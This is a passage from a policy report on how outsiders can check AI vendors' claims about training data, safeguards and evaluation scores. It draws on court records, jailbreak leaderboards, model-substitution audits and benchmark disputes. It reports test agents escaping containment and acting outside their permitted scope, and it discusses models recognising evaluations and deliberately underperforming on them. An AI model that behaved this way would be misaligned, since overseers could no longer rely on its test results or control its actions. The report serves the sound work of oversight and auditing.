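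The difficulty is finding a segment that contains hidden data. If a developer hid extra data in half of 100 segments, re-running five at random would catch at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. If all the extra data were in one segment, the chance would be 5 percent. A large addition to one segment makes the model change more than expected, which helps the verifier find it, but a modest addition may not.

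Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It is weakest at checking a vendor's claim to have left out a particular set of documents, which is the claim vendors have most reason to make falsely.

The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers, because that data doesn't exist before training. Even OLMo 2's published recipe ends with two stages of reinforcement learning. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the company's most valuable secrets. It must also read the code as well as run it, because "training" code could overwrite the model with values hidden in the data, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, rates this kind of verification as still needing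 more research and development.

Another proposal, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is to account for all of a developer's computing power. The developer would show verified receipts for every job its data centres ran, and the total would have to match their capacity. This could support a claim that the company did not train a model above a certain size. It would be much less useful for a claim about books in the training data unless the receipts also identified the data. A thousand books of 100,000 tokens each are only 0.001 percent of a 10-trillion-token training run, far too little to show up as missing capacity.

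### Proving it without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could publish a fingerprint of its dataset and prove that training on exactly that dataset produced the model, without showing an auditor the dataset or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that adds a later stage in which auditors can request further calculations on what the developer has committed to.

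The obstacle is computing time, since the proof has to cover every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical versions handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A later system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step on VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that pace, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run above would take more than six months to prove, even if each step took no longer than for VGG-11.

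Liang and colleagues report proofs for much larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters and about 131 seconds of proving time for the main operations, but they achieved this by leaving out training. The developer cryptographically commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. An auditor could use this to run a membership test without seeing the model, but the result would have all the weaknesses of membership inference. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning, but not to the original training.

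Even if it were practical to produce a proof of the whole training run, it would not show where the data came from, because a pirated copy of a novel can contain exactly the same words as a purchased one.

### What court-ordered disclosure revealed

Courts can make a company hand over its records, including those that show how it got its data. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. According to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from another, PiLiMi, in July 2022, knowing they were pirated. Earlier in 2021, a co-founder had downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, according to a passage quoted in infoDOCKET's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training Its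 LLMs* (2025).

Evidence that a company downloaded a book doesn't prove that it trained a model on it. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the court record supplied part of the missing evidence, showing that Anthropic trained its Claude models on texts selected from a central library that began with these downloads. Judge Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that acquiring them from pirate sites was not.

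The records were detailed enough to identify individual books. Alsup ordered Anthropic to give the authors' lawyers the titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs of the pirated books by August 1, 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). The law firm Benesch notes that the catalogues also contained hash values, which help tell files apart. Alsup left Books3 out of the class action because its poorer records made titles and authors too hard to identify, so a company with worse records might have faced a smaller claim.

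Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, and another judge gave it final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

The writers achieved this without proving that Claude could recite their books. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither these writers nor the plaintiffs in a similar suit against Meta showed that substantial amounts of their text could be extracted from the models. Extraction mattered more in Germany, where a court ruled against OpenAI and held that both a model's outputs and the text memorised inside it can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

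*Bartz* shows what evidence could expose a false attestation about training data, although it was a copyright case and did not establish that Anthropic had made one. Regulators have similar powers to obtain evidence, and the FTC probably relied on company records when it disputed how many faces IntelliVision had used for training.

But disclosure is slow. More than four years passed between the first downloads and Alsup's order, and the authors needed grounds to sue before they could demand the files. A company that keeps few records or settles early may never have to reveal much.

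The table compares what each method can currently do for the main types of claim.

| Claim | Tests on the finished model | Training records and re-runs | Zero-knowledge proofs | Court-ordered disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We used this document" | Extraction or a planted marker can confirm it; membership inference alone can't | Can confirm it if the record is genuine | Small models only | Can confirm it if records survive |
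| "We used this collection" | Markers can confirm it; other tests need closely matched unused documents and a good reference model | Can confirm it, and can expose large overstatements | Small models only | Can confirm it if records survive |
| "We did not use this document or collection" | Can refute it, never confirm it | Can expose large hidden additions but may miss small ones | Small models only, and only for the run that the proof covers | Can refute it; can confirm it only if records are complete |
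| "We obtained the data lawfully" | No | Only if the records include purchases and licences | No | Yes, if records of the source survive |

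## Can claims about safeguards be checked?

A developer's claim about safeguards describes a running service, so it can be true one day and false the next, whereas a claim about training data describes something that has already happened. For example, a vendor might promise to screen all traffic to its model for requests about biological weapons. Checking whether it keeps that promise means answering four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

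| Question | Evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter exist? | Design documents, code and approval records | Engineers may never have installed what the documents describe |
| Is it switched on in the product that customers use? | Configuration files and server logs | The vendor keeps the logs |
| Does it work? | Adversarial testing, in which experts try to get past it | The experts may miss an attack that somebody else finds |
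| Does it still work after updates? | Continuous monitoring, with fresh tests after each change | A new attack can defeat a filter that nobody has changed |

A customer can partly check a vendor's claim that it filters requests by sending one the filter should block. If the service blocks it, some safeguard was working for that account at that moment. If the request goes through, the customer can't tell whether the filter is weak, switched off or missing.

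### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers send a model n harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the trials are independent, the calculation used earlier for Pieces' hallucination rate also gives a 95 percent upper bound on the model's failure rate, p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. At that rate, ten million such requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

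The rule works well for checking whether a filter is switched on. An auditor could draw 3,000 requests at random from the vendor's logs and confirm that the filter examined each one, which would mean it missed at most about 0.1 percent of logged traffic. Since the logs might be incomplete, the auditor could also send 60 requests through ordinary customer accounts, spread across products in proportion to their traffic, and then look for them in the logs. If 5 percent of traffic never reached the logs, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 60 was missing.

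The same rule can be badly misleading about whether the filter stops attackers, because it covers only requests like those in the test set. Attackers look for requests unlike those, and they reuse and share whatever works.

In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, blocked every harmful request FAR.AI put to it directly. When FAR.AI used three attack strategies, between 98 and 100 percent of attempts succeeded. A tester who had sent 3,000 direct requests would have put the failure rate at no more than 0.1 percent, an estimate that would have been valid only for direct requests.

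Trials also have to be independent. If testers reword each of 100 requests 30 times, they have 3,000 trials, but a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. The real bound could be closer to 3 percent, the figure for 100 trials.

### Is it the model the vendor described?

Good test results are of little use to customers if the vendor serves them a different model from the one tested. The vendor might do this because a smaller or compressed model costs less to run.

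The check is easiest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a tester can run a genuine copy for comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a commercial service (set A) and the same number from the genuine model (set B). They then calculated

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

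where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and similarity is the number of positions at which two answers match. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models about 77 percent of the time (the median across the alterations tried).

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, each of them one company's service for one model, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints didn't match the weights Meta had published. Chance can't explain that many, because at the threshold they chose, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 31 endpoints that did match.

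A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. Compression, watermarking or a mistake in the settings can also change the answers, and whether any of these makes a claim false depends on what the provider promised. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes of this kind. Some endpoints, however, were as far from the genuine model as an entirely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

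Gao and colleagues assumed that the provider wasn't trying to evade detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the genuine one. When the compressed model supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the mixture only about 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official driving cycle.

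Some interfaces also report the probability the model gave each token. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities are much stronger evidence than text alone, but a provider can stop reporting them. The researchers concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and that specialised hardware is the most promising alternative.

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does better on mixtures. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an honest provider's choice of settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers coming from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, a version of Gao and colleagues'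 test detected nothing. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform, and the new test detected nothing even with 400 requests.

The test wrongly flagged the 26 honest endpoints no more than 6.9 percent of the time, so a single positive result is a reason to repeat the test before accusing anyone. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

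For closed models, a tester can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers by sending a set of identifying questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (46 percent) failed. In trials where the researchers knew the right answer, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions.

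Passing also did little to guarantee that a reseller's service behaved like the original. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 percent for Google's own service. Under one type of attack, they scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, while Google's service scored 0.90, so testing Gemini's safeguards through these resellers would have made the model look safer than it was.

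Outsiders have no reference copy for checking whether the developer itself is serving the model it described. Comparing the service's answers with its earlier ones can reveal a change, but not whether customers now get the version that was safety-tested. Substitution tests also reveal little about filters. A filter that blocks one request in 100,000 does not change ordinary answers, so a vendor could switch it off without affecting the test result.

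### What published safeguard tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard it is to get past the safeguards of leading models. It looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers had found one in every system they examined. The effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the other's.

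AISI found that protection was also uneven within a single model. Developers had made the most progress on biological misuse, and it was often easier to get answers to other harmful requests. A vendor that says it has strong safeguards may therefore have them for little besides biological misuse.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The testers tried 1,000 attacks assembled at random from a set of common techniques and 500 assembled by experts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

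| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The zeros are good results, but by the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,000 random attacks means that up to 0.3 percent of the attacks in the same pool could still work. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful. FAR.AI itself warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a clean result is not "a certificate of safety". The warning was apt, since according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.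 Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. An announcement that the update had improved biological safeguards would have been true, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that safeguards in general had improved.

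Government testers in the United States have concentrated on Chinese open-weight models. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also failed to stop it from attempting such work. Earlier NIST tests found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

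CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, not Z.ai's commercial service, so its results don't cover any extra filters Z.ai runs there. For open-weight models, though, a developer's filters offer limited protection, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

These tests reveal a lot about how strong safeguards are but little about whether vendors told the truth. Z.ai had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no figure to contradict. FAR.AI notes that developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, by comparison with their previous model. A claim such as "more robust than our last model" can be true of a model that anyone can break for $58. Vendors' claims would be much easier to test if they stated which attacks the safeguards withstood, how long experts had tried to break them, and which version of the product the experts attacked.

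### What customers never see

Vendors also make claims about measures that customers never encounter: controls on their own staff's use of models, containment during tests, security against theft, and enough staff to act on warnings. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. OpenAI's escaped test agents became known only because they attacked Hugging Face.

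AISI had its own containment failure during a routine test of hacking skills. With internet access allowed and misuse filters switched off, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The evidence was in the records of the runs, so someone who had only used the public versions of those models could not have found it.

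An investigator would need different material for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Records | Interviews, visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on internal use | Staff permissions, logs of internal use, alerts and what followed them | Engineers who use unreleased models; a trial of the internal monitoring |
| Containment during tests | Network settings, complete records of test runs, incident reports | Staff who ran the tests; an attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment |
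| Security against theft | A list of everyone who can copy the weights, access logs, results of simulated break-ins | Security staff; visits to offices and data centres |
| Staffing and escalation | Rosters, records of who raised a concern and who decided what to do | Staff at several levels, without their managers present; an unannounced drill |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, asks for much of the same material, including records of decisions, information about past incidents, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. Aviation shows that record-keeping on this scale is feasible. According to Kierans and colleagues, its software standard requires documentation that authorities can trace through a program's whole life.

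Their account of nuclear power in Japan shows why an investigator shouldn't stop at the documents. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, operators followed formal compliance procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts about safety. An AI company could likewise have a written rule that any engineer may halt a dangerous test, while its staff all know that using the rule would hurt their chances of promotion. Interviews are the best chance of discovering that. A drill can test the rest of the procedure. The investigator triggers a realistic alert at three in the morning and times how long someone with the authority to stop the test takes to respond.

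Outsiders have begun to test some internal safeguards. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. This testing depends on the companies' cooperation, and AISI described its earlier security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

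## Can reported evaluation results be checked?

Anyone with access to a vendor's model can rerun a public test to check the score the vendor reported. But a reported score can mislead in several ways, and rerunning the test catches only some of them.

| What is wrong with the reported result | Would re-running the test catch it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor invented the number | Yes, if the vendor stated its settings |
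| The vendor tested a different model from the one it released | Yes, if the tester uses the released model |
| The vendor reported the best of many runs | Partly; a fresh run tends to score lower, but the gap can look like chance |
| The vendor left out failures | Yes for missing questions; no for whole tests it never mentioned |
| The model saw the questions in training | No, because it will do equally well again |
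| The test doesn't measure what the vendor says it measures | No |
| The model behaves differently during tests | No |

### Which Llama 4 came second?

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted Llama 4 Maverick's second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to The Decoder (2025), Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version", and the standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena, which runs the site, tested it. Scores on the site are often close together, so a modest drop in score can lower a model's rank by many places.

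LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because services had not finished setting the models up. That could explain poor answers elsewhere, but not why the leaderboard entry was a different model.

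Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had almost no involvement in the company's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

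### The best of 27

Within weeks, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) raised a broader complaint about the same leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. Providers could keep the scores of unreleased variants secret.

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. If chance moves each score around the true one with a standard deviation s, then on average

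best score ≈ true score + c × s

where c grows with the number of entries. It is about 0.6 for two entries, 1.5 for ten and 2 for 27. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a vendor that entered the same model 27 times could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. (Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

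LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of those two scores overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but a vendor exploits noise when it picks its best score. LMArena's better argument is about the size of the gain from picking, which gradually shrinks as new votes arrive after a release. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 5.

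Singh and colleagues had simulated far larger gains, though their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of around 65. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose the spread used in their simulation. A vendor's actual gain depends on how much its variants differ, which the vendor knows much better than outsiders do. If one variant really is better and the vendor releases it, the higher score is deserved.

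LMArena denied favouring large companies and said any provider could test several variants. It promised that when a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Simon Willison, a blogger, complained that an earlier reply had skipped the main point, that unpublished scores let vendors game the ranking and hide how good they are at building models.

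### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which most rivals scored about 2 percent. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which built the test, measured about 10 percent after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

OpenAI said the two models were different. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a lot of computing power on each answer. Maity reports in *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* that another employee, Wenda Zhou, said OpenAI had since optimised o3 for cost and everyday usefulness. Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems. Because the model, the computing power and the questions all differed, the gap is not evidence that OpenAI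 invented its number. But a customer who bought access to o3 because of the December score got a weaker model.

An independent test result can become outdated in the same way. ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets abstract puzzles for AI models, tested the December version of o3 and verified scores of 76 percent, or 88 percent with more computing power. The released o3 scored 41 percent on the same test at its low setting and 53 percent at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

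At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30 percent. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back, and noted that the puzzles the model answered tended to be easier. A less careful tester could have advertised "82 percent of completed tasks", which would have been literally true.

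Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's 300 core problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this relationship, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about it. These facts don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but re-running the same problems couldn't rule that out. Testing o3 on the 50 problems with withheld solutions could help.

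### An announcement that kept changing

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew the blog post and then republished it with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies:

| Reported result | First version | Later that day | By the evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
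| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on hard mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on hard mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimates. Variation of that size can't easily explain Fable's drop of almost ten points. But OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, and an engineer at another company told Forlini that last-minute changes are common. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI altered a score to deceive.

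Outsiders can at least compare the mathematics scores, but the hallucination test is OpenAI's own. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that OpenAI's technical report on Astra did not even say how many questions the test had. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether 2 or 4.2 percent was right.

The Arc Prize Foundation found that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during a task) and 63 percent with the standard one. Both scores were correct. OpenAI's post reported 99.99 percent. A buyer can learn little from such a score unless the vendor also names the harness.

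### How often do reported scores hold up?

The disputes above came to light because something looked odd, so they are weak evidence about reported scores in general. Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison by re-running GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's results.

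This is good evidence that developers rarely invent scores on a famous test that others can repeat, but weaker evidence about small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points for the comparison to flag it. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, with Llama 4 Maverick's exceeding it by the most, 2.8 points. Maverick's score still passed, so a vendor can report one test fairly while its entry on another misleads.

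Other models have larger gaps. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55 percent over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, which vendors often don't publish. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. When the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A", Llama 4 Scout's overall score on its index rose from 36 to 43, The Decoder reports.

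### When the test is the problem

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Experts found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular function name that the task had not given.

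That makes about 82 defective tasks, or 16 percent of the set. A model that solved every sound task and none of the defective ones would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

Contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data, raised scores instead. The auditors got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible, and on one of these its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. An honest vendor could have run this test correctly and still overstated its model's skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged others to do the same.

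An auditor can address contamination by using new questions, but has to keep them secret from the vendor. The vendor also doesn't want to hand its model to the auditor.

### A signature from the chip

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this standoff that uses a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what runs inside. The chip can also produce a hardware attestation, a signature that proves which code it ran and on which data.

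The audit itself works like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software together with the public half of the key.
3. The vendor and the auditor each check the signature. The vendor then encrypts its model with the key and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the sealed environment can open either of them.
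4. The environment runs the test and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each input. The chip signs one record that ties everything together:

 signature( H(model), H(test code and questions), result, software fingerprint )

5. The record goes into a public log. An outsider verifies the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compares the hashes with the published ones.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they compressed to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

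The prototype worked but was slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). A test that needed a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about an hour and a half. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 for the model on a GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that matches its figure for an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the sealed environment itself only about doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times on newer GPUs that support the technique.

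Compression also lowered the share of general knowledge questions the model got right, from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. The procedure can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the signed score is still the compressed model's.

### What the signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but not that customers are using that model. Schnabl and colleagues address this in the last stage of their design, where the vendor also serves customers from a sealed environment. The environment won't load a model with the wrong hash, and it signs every reply. This would prevent model substitution, but only in products that run this way, and the prototype is far too slow for a commercial chatbot.

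The chip would sign a score on a flawed test, such as SWE-bench Verified, just as it would sign a score on a good one. The signature also doesn't prove that the vendor published its bad results. The vendor could run a public test repeatedly and submit only one record to the log. An auditor who supplies a secret test would notice repeated runs, because the auditor has to load the questions each time.

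Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is Amazon, a company that develops its own AI models. Researchers have broken similar protections by observing a computation's side effects, by interrupting it at chosen moments, and by feeding the processor false information about where data sits in memory. These attacks are especially worrying in an audit because the vendor may own the machine and could tamper with it. Running the audit on several makers' chips would let readers choose which signature to trust, but breaking any one of those chips would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

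### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor could rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware maker. As in the scheme by Liang and colleagues described earlier, the vendor commits to its model's weights and then proves that they produce the claimed score on given questions. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the test, and a vendor that cheats has only a negligible chance of passing. Some versions require a trusted setup, as *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) notes. Somebody must generate secret numbers at the start and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

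The vendor has to see the questions to compute the proof. If the auditor reveals them only after the vendor has committed to its weights, the vendor can't train that model on them, but the auditor then needs new questions for the next model.

South and colleagues proposed proofs of this kind for model evaluations in 2024. Schnabl and colleagues, who have a rival method to promote, describe that approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Researchers have since applied such proofs to a far larger model than the sealed-hardware prototype ran:

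| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 48 times the cost of a GPU | The hardware maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Still "computationally intensive", on ordinary processors | Cryptography |

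The DeepSeek result shows that size alone is no longer a barrier. Its developers expect a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but they had not built one and were looking for funding. For now, sealed hardware seems more practical for a long evaluation, and a proof makes more sense for a short one where nobody trusts the hardware. Neither method reveals tests that the vendor ran elsewhere and did not report.

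### Registering the test in advance

Medical researchers deal with selective reporting by registering a trial before they run it, and AI vendors could do the same. Before testing, the vendor would publish a hash of the model and name the test, the harness, the computing power per answer, the scoring rule and the number of runs. Each run would then get a serial number and a signed entry in a log that nobody can edit. If the vendor registered five runs and the log contains only numbers 1, 2, 3 and 5, readers can see that run 4 is missing and ask why. A corrected score would appear as a new entry with a reason, so readers could see the change without searching archived web pages.

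Singh and colleagues want a simpler version of this for Chatbot Arena, in which every score would become public on submission, no score could be retracted, and each provider could test perhaps three variants at a time. Epoch AI already publishes every answer and its score for most of the tests it runs itself. Because full logs expose the questions, Epoch AI makes visitors solve a puzzle to keep out bots that collect training data.

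A vendor could still test variants privately on machines that keep no log, then register only the one that scored best. The registered score is still fair if the run uses new questions, because the luck that helped that variant in private testing does not carry over. Much of that luck does carry over if the questions are reused, so registration works best with an auditor who holds back unseen questions. Sealed hardware could keep those questions secret.

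### When the model recognises the test

Every method so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, undermines that assumption. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the official driving cycle, but an AI model may learn to recognise evaluations without anyone at the company intending it. This is because tests tend to have tidy set-ups and unlikely scenarios, and descriptions of them are widely available online.

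In 2025 Needham and colleagues measured how well leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group had 0.92. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

A model that recognises a test may not act differently in it, and changes in behaviour are harder to measure than recognition. A model that detects a test might refuse harmful requests more reliably, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, or it might hide a dangerous skill. Other researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations.

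A vendor could then publish an accurate score from a registered run, with a valid signature from the chip, and still mislead customers about the product. Under the definitions used here, a claim such as "the model refuses these requests" would be both a false attestation and an honest error, at least until the vendor had reason to suspect the problem. Repeating the test would give the same misleading result. A better check would be to compare the score with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, but the records of that behaviour are on the vendor's servers.

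## Do outside auditors catch false attestations?

An outside auditor can ask for records that a vendor would never publish, including logs of how a model behaves in ordinary use. But a vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor may get one that doesn't check carefully. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from western India, where economists ran an experiment on the auditors of polluting factories.

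### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

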